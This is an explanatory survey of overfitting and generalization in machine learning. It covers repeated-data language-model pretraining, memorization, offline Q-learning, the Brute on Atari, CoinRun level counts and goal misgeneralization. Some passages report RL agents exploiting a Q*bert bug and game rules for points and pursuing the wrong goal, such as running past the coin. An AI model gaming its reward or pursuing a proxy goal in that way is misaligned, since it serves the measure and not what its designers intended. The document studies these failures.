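Ni and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so these models also get a new prediction task from the same text. Their loss still fell at first and then rose. A formula fitted to 21,345 runs predicts that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss started to rise.

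### Repeating only part of the text

Real corpora contain many copies of some documents, even after cleaning. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents and kept the other 90% fresh. They could fill that 10% with a large pool of documents repeated a few times or a tiny pool repeated thousands of times.

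Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 344 million parameters did worst with about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and one with 34 million did worst with about 1,400 repeats of some 50,000 tokens. Across the experiments, the highest loss was 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a run without repeats. The larger model's worst run was only as good as a run without repeats that used 67% as much computing power. This estimate relies on a curve with three constants fitted to six runs, so the existence of a peak is better established than the 67% figure.

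Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, where fitting the duplicates competes with fitting everything else. The toy network of Henighan and colleagues also did worst between the stage where it stored examples and the stage where it stored features. The models that partly recovered at thousands of repeats kept receiving fresh text, so their recovery is not evidence that a model trained only on a fixed corpus would recover.

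### A second rise in performance

Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on 800 million tokens of maths text, mixed with varying amounts of web text, and tested it on 500 maths problems. Accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked after about 30 passes over the maths text with 50 million tokens of web text in each cycle, about 125 passes with 150 million, and about 175 with 800 million. Growing overconfidence alone, as in the linear classifier, can't explain this fall in accuracy.

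Their explanation is that repeating text helps most when the model has begun to forget it. Their measurements suggest that a model of this size loses most of its memory of a passage within 1 to 5 billion tokens of further training. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because adding web text both lengthens the interval between repeats and changes the training data.

In some runs, including the one with the least web text, performance rose again after its first decline. Zuo and colleagues suggest a possible link to grokking but did not investigate it. Maths solutions share exact rules, as the entries of an addition table do, so a model is more likely to learn a rule late in training here than on general web text. But the pattern comes from one model size and one subject, and it could have other causes.

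### Storing text word for word

A model can overfit without being able to recite its training text. Zuo and colleagues measure memorization by whether the loss on a passage stays low, while privacy researchers test whether the model can reproduce the passage. The studies of repeated pretraining above mostly report loss, so evidence about recitation comes from other experiments.

*FictionalQA* (2025) connects memorization and overfitting most directly. In its experiment, pretrained models were trained further on invented documents mixed with web text. Over more epochs, the models more often reproduced the last 50 tokens of these documents exactly, while the loss on held-out documents fell and then rose. They reproduced almost nothing from invented documents outside the training set, which rules out lucky guesses. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a model memorizes text when pretrained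 from scratch.

Language models can recite training text before they overfit. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved copies from different stages of training. It counts a passage as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens, continues with exactly the next 32. Much of the memorization happened early in training. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that a passage has to occur several times before a model can reproduce it, and that each additional repeat then has less effect. In a single pass, memorization mostly affects text that recurs within the corpus, such as boilerplate, but over many epochs every passage recurs.

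Even so, a model doesn't always learn to reproduce text it sees repeatedly. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training objective. The developers inserted book passages into the corpus up to 128 times, but the models' continuations resembled the originals no more than they resembled unrelated books. What a model memorizes from a fixed corpus therefore depends on the objective as well as the number of passes.

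### What endless passes would lead to

None of these runs continued until the model stopped changing, so the final state has to be inferred. Without weight decay, a large enough network could learn to predict almost every token in its corpus, because long passages rarely begin the same way and then continue differently. Its weights could then grow without end, as the linear classifier's do. The held-out loss would probably rise without limit, because new text is partly unpredictable and a very confident model will often be badly wrong. A network too small to fit its corpus is less able to become overconfident, which is consistent with the lack of a clear rise in held-out loss in Chai and Xiong's smallest models.

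With weight decay, the held-out loss should settle at a finite level, which could be well above the best loss during training. Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time, and no change, including a longer run, improved the models that stopped after 8 or 16 epochs. But Min's results show that a different combination of settings can make far more epochs useful. Some combination might make the final loss as low as the best loss, though none of these studies demonstrates this.

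The floor of 3.43 is a different kind of limit, because it comes from increasing model size while stopping each model at its best epoch count. If each model were instead trained forever, the loss could approach a much higher value as model size increased. In Chai and Xiong's unregularized runs, larger models got worse faster after passing their best point.

A late recovery, like the second descent in some image classifiers, also remains possible. Kubo and colleagues' largest network started to recover only after about 7,000 epochs, while Chen and colleagues stopped most runs at 100. A test on this scale would be feasible. Training Chen and colleagues' model on their small corpus for 7,000 epochs would take about 4.7 × 10^20 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than three times what Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model used in 20 epochs.

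## Reinforcement learning from one recording or one deterministic game

A text corpus contains the actual next token for every prediction a language model makes in training. A log of actions and rewards gives a reinforcement learner less information, because it contains results only for the actions that somebody took, and some of those results were luck. Still, if the problem is small enough to represent in a table, mathematicians can state exactly what endless training on such a log converges to.

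### The best policy for the log

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with a number Q(s,a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible after that. To replay a log, the method draws a recorded step at random, in which action a in state s brought a reward r and led to a state s′. It then moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards

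r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that endless replay makes the table converge to the optimal values for an environment constructed from the log, provided the updates shrink at a suitable rate, as usual with Q-learning. This environment has the same states and actions as the real one, but the probability that an action leads to a given next state is the fraction of its recorded tries that did. An action with no recorded tries ends the episode at once and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) bases its analysis on the same kind of count-based environment, and both papers call the gap between this environment's values and the real ones extrapolation error.

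Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.6. The log contains one try of A, with a reward of 1, and three tries of B, with rewards of 3, 0 and 3. In the environment constructed from this log, B gives 3 with probability 2/3, so its expected reward is 2. Q(A) converges to 1 and Q(B) to 2, so the limiting policy always picks B. In the real environment, that policy averages 0.6 per episode, while always picking A would give 1.

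As in the earlier example of the small grid, more replay can't correct the error. Such a log isn't especially rare. The probability that B pays out at least twice in three tries is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%. With 30 recorded tries, the chance that B looks better than A falls to 2.6%.

An agent that can still act would correct this overestimate by choosing B and seeing its actual rewards. With average luck, eight more tries bring the mean reward for B down to (6 + 8 × 0.6)/11, or 0.98, and the agent switches to A. Acting doesn't automatically correct underestimates, though. If a good action fails on its first few tries and the agent then avoids it, the agent gets no further evidence about it. This is one reason agents keep making some random moves.

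If we add an action C that does not appear in the log, no update ever changes Q(C), so it keeps its starting value. The limiting policy still picks B if the table starts at 0, but it picks C if the table starts at 5, regardless of C's actual reward.

In a deterministic environment, one recorded try of an action in a given state shows exactly what it does there. For this case, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning restricted to recorded actions does at least as well, from any state in the log, as the policy that produced the log.

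### Neural networks on a fixed log

Most problems of interest have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a deep learner called DDPG on three fixed logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One log came from an agent that explored with a lot of random noise, and another came from a trained expert. The third came from an ordinary DDPG agent that was learning from the same data at the same time. On all three logs, the agent that learned only from the log did much worse than the agent that produced it. On the third log this happened in every trial, even though both agents used the same algorithm and examples. With the expert's data, the agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task.

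The cause is the max in the update. The network's estimate for a recorded step depends on its estimate for the best action in the next state, and if that action isn't in the log, the network must extrapolate its value. The max favours actions whose values are overestimated, and the next update passes the error back to earlier states. In a table, the value of a missing action would stay where it started, but in a network it moves whenever training changes the shared weights, and nothing in the log corrects it. In the Hopper experiments, the value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. An agent that could act would try the overrated action and learn that its value was lower.

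As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues propose letting the policy choose only among actions similar to those in the log. This rules out any better action that the log lacks, but it removes most of the guessing.

Smaller problems can show the same decline. *NFQ2.0* (2025) revisits CartPole, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It trained new networks on 134 episodes from an earlier run, with no further exploration. All three runs performed well after about 64 to 80 rounds of value updates. Performance later degraded, and the paper advises stopping before then.

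Language models trained on a fixed set of their own answers also peak early. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained for 400 updates on a pool of recorded answers to maths problems, each with a reward, without generating any new answers. With the best of four methods, accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 33.0% to 59.8% in 240 updates and then declined. Two of the other methods also peaked at 240 updates. Accuracy declined as the model moved further from the one that had produced the answers, so that the pool represented its behaviour less and less well.

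*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports a related failure when replaying the updates of an earlier reinforcement learning run on the archived answers from each stage of that run. Small numerical differences are enough to make the copy drift from the original. With a standard correction for the mismatch, the copy matched the original until about step 600, then dropped sharply and recovered only in part. Maximum-likelihood training on archived answers, which raises their probability, stayed close to the run it was meant to reproduce.

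### The Brute

An agent in a simulator can collect new data, so it avoids these problems. But if the simulator is deterministic, the agent may need only a stored list of moves. Atari games are a well-known case because, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, the console had no source of randomness of its own. Programmers wrote a fixed seed into the game and advanced the random-number generator once per frame, including on the title screen. Playthroughs differed because human players took an unpredictable time to press start. A program that starts at the same frame every time gets the same game.

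In 2015, Marc Bellemare and co-authors introduced the Brute, an algorithm that exploits determinism. It keeps a branching record of every sequence of moves it has played and the score each one earned. It plays the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move, which starts a new branch. If the new branch earns more, it becomes the best sequence. One try gives a branch's exact score, because the same moves always have the same result. The Brute also records the screen, but in a deterministic game this adds no information, because the moves determine what the screen shows.

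With unlimited time, the Brute would try every action sequence of a given length and keep the best. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, by Marlos Machado, Bellemare and co-authors, reports that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The paper then tests "sticky" actions, where at each time step the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of executing the agent's new one. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training with and without sticky actions. Sarsa here is a linear learner with hand-designed image features, and DQN is a neural network.

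| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while the two learned agents kept at least 80% of theirs. If every move in a plan differs from the one before, the chance that ten moves in a row take effect on time is 0.75^10, or about 6%. The Brute therefore almost never returns to a situation it has already recorded, and it cannot treat a similar screen as the same situation.

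Even without sticky actions, the Brute did worse than both learned agents in Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest. Fifty million frames were far too few for it to approach its limit in those games. A learner that responds to the screen can reuse what it learned in one part of a game in another part, which the Brute can't do.

The table does not show that the policies DQN learned in the deterministic games were robust. All three agents trained from scratch with sticky actions, so the results show that DQN *can* learn to handle disturbances when training includes them. Hausknecht and Stone instead tested two sets of finished agents on 61 games, one evolved on fully deterministic games and the other with a random move 0.5% of the time. Random moves at even this low rate drastically reduced the scores of the agents from the deterministic games. Occasionally repeating the last move reduced their scores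 just as much but had very little effect on the other set. In the undisturbed games, however, the agents trained with randomness scored lower, which suggests that training in the deterministic game rewards some reliance on exact timing.

Randomizing only the start of a game is a weaker test. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that methods like the Brute still perform well when a game begins with a random number of idle moves, because everything after the start remains deterministic.

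### One level of Zelda

An agent can learn to respond to the screen and still be useless outside its training level. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a simple version of the dungeons in *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to fetch a key and leave through a door, and scores extra points for killing enemies. Each agent saw only the pixels and trained on a single level for 60 million steps. The table gives scores on five human-designed levels, averaged over four agents per training level.

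| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| Random moves | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Trained only on level 0 | **6.97** | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Trained only on level 4 | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | **5.93** |

The agents reached 87% and 74% of the highest possible score on their own levels. On the other levels, they scored close to zero and did worse than random moves in five of eight cases. Random moves sometimes lead to something useful, whereas a policy that fits one maze may keep walking into a wall in another.

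Justesen and colleagues conclude that the agents merely memorized sequences of actions. The scores support the slightly weaker claim that what the agents learned did not transfer to other levels. An agent that had learned which way to turn at each visible landmark of level 0, rather than a fixed list of actions, would fail just as badly elsewhere. Sticky actions would distinguish these two kinds of agent on the training level, but the experiment did not include them. Either way, 60 million steps in one level did not produce a policy for the whole game, and learning one would have raised the agents' scores on that level very little.

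The effect of training from a single starting state depends on the task. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* trained agents from one random seed, so that every episode started in the same state, and tested them on 100 other seeds. Agents that balanced a pole using four measurements, such as its angle, did about as well on the new starting states as on the one they trained on, but agents that used images did worse. In a harder task, throwing a ball into the correct one of five boxes, the agent first learned a simple policy that helped a little on new starting states. With more training, it fitted its one starting state better, and its performance on the others fell.

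The same work tested memorization by multiplying the rewards in parts of the state space by random numbers fixed for each seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the altered rewards, much like the image classifiers that learned random labels. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not memorize so many different versions and mostly learned the true task, unless the randomness was extreme.

### A bug worth a million points

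In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy. Each step of this method plays one game with each of 798 randomly altered copies of a network, then moves the network's weights towards the 50 highest-scoring copies. One resulting agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not identify, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points before reaching the time limit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gives the previous state of the art as about 24,000 points and adds that the score could apparently have kept growing indefinitely.

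This is quirk exploitation, and it succeeds by the measure the agent trained on, which was the game's score. The bug earned about 40 times the previous state of the art, so using it is optimal unless some other way of playing scores higher. It is not overfitting, because the bug would also raise the score in further games of Q\*bert in the same emulator.

The agent did not execute the trick reliably, however. The 30 test games differed only in the number of idle moves at the start, yet the same network scored low in 22 of them. Its average over all 30 was still about 263,000, roughly 11 times the previous state of the art. The two other runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, so whether a run of this length finds the bug depends partly on chance.

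Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe an agent that uses the rules of Q\*bert in an unintended way. It stops trying to complete the level, waits for an enemy to come close, and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life but gains enough points from the enemy's death to earn a new one, and it repeats the cycle.

A bug can also limit the score, however long the agent trains. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes one in the emulator's version of Montezuma's Revenge, where the score counter returns to zero after a million points and the emulator treats this as a reward of minus one million. Without a fix, no policy can accumulate more than about a million points in one game, and the best policy stops just short of the rollover. After the researchers patched the emulator, their agent substantially exceeded the human record of 1.2 million. Another bug prevents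 the player from reaching the next level on the last life. Since losing a life doesn't reduce the score, one version of the agent had learned to sacrifice lives as a shortcut, and it often reached the end of a level unable to continue. The researchers fixed this by ending each training episode at the first death.

### Early experience and the ability to learn

The limit of Q-learning with a table doesn't depend on the order the data arrive in, but with neural networks the order can have a permanent effect. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on those, and then returned to normal training with one update per step. After almost a million new steps, the agent had still not recovered.

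Poor data do not explain this, even though an agent that runs badly sees little good running. Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new network. Using data that the old network could no longer learn from, the new network improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's weights to random values at regular intervals, while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised one method's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers quickly. An agent that is reset regularly therefore never settles on one set of weights, however long it trains.

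*AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialized network. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in an environment that never changes. A simulated ant was trained to walk for 50 million steps using PPO, which updates the policy on recent experience and then discards that experience. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

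The environment was fixed, but the ant's behaviour kept changing the data. The network's weights grew steadily, and most of its units became dormant. A penalty on large weights reduced the damage, but it made the weights too small for the agent to commit to a good way of walking. Dohare and colleagues did better by combining a slight penalty with *continual backpropagation*, which gives a tiny fraction of the least-used units new random weights at each step.

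Researchers have not settled on a cause of plasticity loss. *AltNet* calls it unknown and notes that weight penalties can make some symptoms worse. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise sped up the loss in harder tasks but could prevent it in easier ones. Resets and similar remedies helped on the two harder tasks, and resets worked better alone than with layer normalization, which rescales the activity of each layer. In the most difficult settings, unstable value estimates did more harm than the gradual loss of plasticity. *The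 Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes another remedy, Sample Weight Decay, and reports that it makes learning more stable across several algorithms.

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) argues that some plateaus may occur because each round of PPO moves the policy too far for the amount of noise in its data, so the policy jumps around a good solution without reaching it. Changing the size of these moves mid-run was enough to cause or end a plateau, which suggests that the network had not permanently lost its ability to learn. Running more copies of the environment at once also helps. In Kinetix, a varied world of two-dimensional physics puzzles, agents trained with standard settings stopped improving within ten billion steps, while one trained with over a million copies was still improving at one trillion. Kinetix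 supplies many different tasks, so this result is not evidence about long training on a single level.

### Collapse in long runs

Language-model agents can also lose skills late in training. *C3* (2026) reports this on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent searches for a product and buys it. The success rate of one agent, trained with PPO and extra rewards for individual steps, fell from 69.0% to 11.2% on 500 tasks. It still searched about as often as before, but its final block of reasoning had become so long and repetitive that it ran into the length limit. Another agent, trained with GDPO and rewarded only for the outcome, fell from 68.8% to 40.2% because it stopped before buying anything. *C3* uses a measure of confidence to correct how much credit each step receives. With this correction, the PPO agent fell only from 66.2% to 60.8%, and the GDPO agent stayed at about 70%.

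*Long-MDR* (2026) describes another kind of collapse, in agents that do long research tasks. An agent's choices normally become less varied as it improves. In these runs, the variety sometimes dropped sharply while the reward was still well below what the agent could eventually reach, and the agent then repeated nearly identical searches. In *Long-MDR*, a rule detects the drop from training statistics and restores the last copy saved before it. Training then continues with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for varied choices until the reward reaches a new plateau. *Long-MDR* applies the larger bonus only after a collapse, because too much pressure to explore earlier in the run can disrupt learning.

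## Game agents trained on a fixed set of levels

The Zelda agents trained on one level and scored close to zero on the others. One remedy is to train on more levels, which makes it harder for the agent to learn each level separately. In games that generate their levels from random seeds, researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on and then test it on new ones. The environment is still fixed, because the set of training levels never grows.

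### How many levels it takes

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to measure this. The character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching the coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a practically unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels solved with each of two kinds of network, averaged over five repeats of the experiment.

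| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

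With 100 training levels, both networks performed 33 percentage points worse on new levels than on training levels. With 4,000, the gap was under 2 points for the deeper network but still 12 for the three-layer one. The number of levels an agent needs to generalize therefore depends on its network as well as on the game.

Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the table doesn't show the limit of training on each set. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million of them, almost all only once. An agent with 100 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times.

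Agents needed many more levels in other games. In randomly generated mazes where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over platforms. Agents trained on 100 of its levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With about 410,000 training levels, they scored 15.2 on both.

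Training on more levels raised even the training score in that game, which rarely happens in image classification. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach the agent skills it needs for the harder ones. With unlimited levels, training converged after about 6 billion steps to a policy they judged close to optimal.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. An agent that could not see the screen still earned half the maximum reward in Procgen's version of CoinRun, so solving 67% of new levels is a weaker result than it seems.

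They also tested what happens when the levels always come in the same order, as in many Atari games. The agent started on the first level, moved on whenever it succeeded, and went back to the first level after any failure. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with the levels in random order showed that these agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training on a single level can also stop learning altogether. In each of eight games, agents trained on one specially chosen hard level earned no reward in 200 million steps, because random moves almost never reached any.

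Regularization narrowed the gap in CoinRun without adding levels. When agents trained on 500 levels, a penalty on large weights, dropout, and random blotches over the image each raised their scores on new levels. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones, or rewarding it for varied choices, helped more than any of these.

### Agents that read the scoreboard

Part of the gap comes from what agents rely on in the image. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, picked out the timer, the scoreboard and background objects such as clouds. These change as the character advances, so on familiar levels the agent can use them to track its progress.

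Song and colleagues say an agent shows observational overfitting when it relies on features of the screen that accompany progress in the training levels but have no bearing on how the game works. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, though small.

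A model with two inputs shows why more training doesn't help. Suppose the right action in any situation is some number a. The first input equals a in every level, while the second equals a in the training level but −a in some others. An agent that outputs w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second is always right in training if w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) on the squared error changes both weights equally and converges to (½, ½). In a level where the second input is −a, this agent outputs 0. More steps in the training level don't change this, because the error there is already zero. Adding a training level where the second input is −a also requires w₁ − w₂ = 1, which leaves (1, 0) as the only solution.

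Song and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-step version of a standard control problem. Gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on irrelevant inputs, so a generalization gap is unavoidable. In simulations of the full problem, the gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

The choice of network also affects how much an agent memorizes and how well it generalizes. In one test, Song and colleagues showed the agent only the irrelevant inputs, so it could succeed only by memorizing. The three-layer network from the CoinRun experiments could memorize 30 levels but not 50. The deeper network from those experiments could memorize 2 but not 5, and a larger version of it could not memorize 2. On CoinRun, the largest network generalized best and the three-layer network worst. But architecture alone was not enough for good generalization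 from few levels. Song and colleagues trained sixteen networks, many of them designed for image classification, on 100 CoinRun levels. All of them scored at least 9 out of 10 on those levels but only between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones.

### Two doors

A reinforcement learner can also fail on new levels for a reason that doesn't arise in image classification. Suppose each level is a room with two doors. One leads out, and the other returns the agent to the room with a reward of -1. The episode ends when the agent gets out or has made 100 attempts. A pattern on the wall shows which door leads out, and the agent has learned the right door for every pattern in its training set. In a new level, the pattern is unfamiliar, and the agent's guess is right half the time.

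| Policy | Average score, training levels | Average score, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the door that seems right | 0 | −50 |
| Choose a door at random each time | −1 | −1 |
| Open the door that seems right, and switch after a failure | 0 | −0.5 |

The policy that always opens the door that seems right is perfect in training. In half of the new levels, it opens the wrong door 100 times, because the room looks the same after every failure and the agent has no memory. A policy that chooses at random fails once on average before it gets out.

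Training eliminates the random policy, because it loses a point per level where a better policy loses none. The policy that switches after a failure would be best on new levels, but training doesn't favor it. An agent that knows the correct door in every training level never fails in training, so its behavior after a failure doesn't affect its reward.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that the best behaviour for an unsure game agent may be one that no training level rewards, because a game goes on after a mistake. An image classifier gives only one answer per image, so choosing the most likely label is its best strategy on both familiar and new images.

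They tested this with small pictures of clothing. The agent guessed what each item was until it got it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN kept making the same wrong guess. Two variants did better on new pictures, one by guessing at random after its first mistake and the other by trying the labels in order of confidence. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

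Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem where the agent can't see everything that determines the outcome. Each training level is fully visible, but a finite set of levels is consistent with many rules about unseen ones. Playing a new level is therefore like playing a game in which one of those rules applies and the agent doesn't know which. They call this game the *epistemic POMDP*. If the assumed probabilities of the rules are right, a policy's expected reward in this game equals its expected reward on new levels.

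In general, the best policy for such a game uses memory, and the best policy without memory makes random choices. For the doors, the best memoryless policy chooses each door in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is right. If the agent is 90% sure of the left door, it should open that door 75% of the time. It then fails 0.6 times on average, compared with 10 times for an agent that always opens the left door.

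Ghosh and colleagues also show that the best policy may take actions that are not the best under any of the possible rules. In their example, a robot looks for the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through every window, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read the maps in the training zoos perfectly, so the map is always the better choice there and training favours it. If the robot would misread one map in five in new zoos, looking through the windows would be better in those zoos.

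The argument may partly explain why random behaviour helped in CoinRun. But the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is in each level, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can do very badly.

Their own method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes disagreement between them. It combines them into one policy that keeps any action at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When PPO trained on only 50 mazes, its score on new mazes eventually fell below that of the random policy it started from. Longer training on a small set of levels can therefore make an agent worse at the game in general.

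### Running past the coin

Agents that train on many levels can play new ones well and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on generated CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. A character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

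Training on a hundred thousand levels would be enough to close the generalization gap in CoinRun, but the coin was in the same place in every level. As in the single maze earlier, "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward, and more levels of the same kind could not change that.

A little variety of the right kind in the training levels can change what agents learn to pursue. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it. If a policy that ignores the coin misses a randomly placed one a little under half the time, it loses only about 1% of its training reward in this set-up, but that loss was evidently enough to change the agents' behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level.

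The variety needed differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

An agent's goal can be hard to identify from its behaviour. In CoinRun, the agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the character could pass through. The agents reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

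PPO also trains a critic, a second network output that estimates the value of each state. The critic gave high values at the end of the level, highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore generalized in different ways, and neither had generalized to the coin.

Two further experiments show how agents can learn the wrong goal. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

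### Goals that survive later training

When several goals fit the training levels equally well, predicting which one an agent will learn requires a theory. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this question with 298 agents in generated mazes. Every episode used a new maze, so the agents could not succeed by memorizing levels. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained to reach a second object. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

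The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. For the 108 agents that trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young fitted one score per object to each agent's choices. In 89.7% of pairs not used for fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the agent trained on a second goal.

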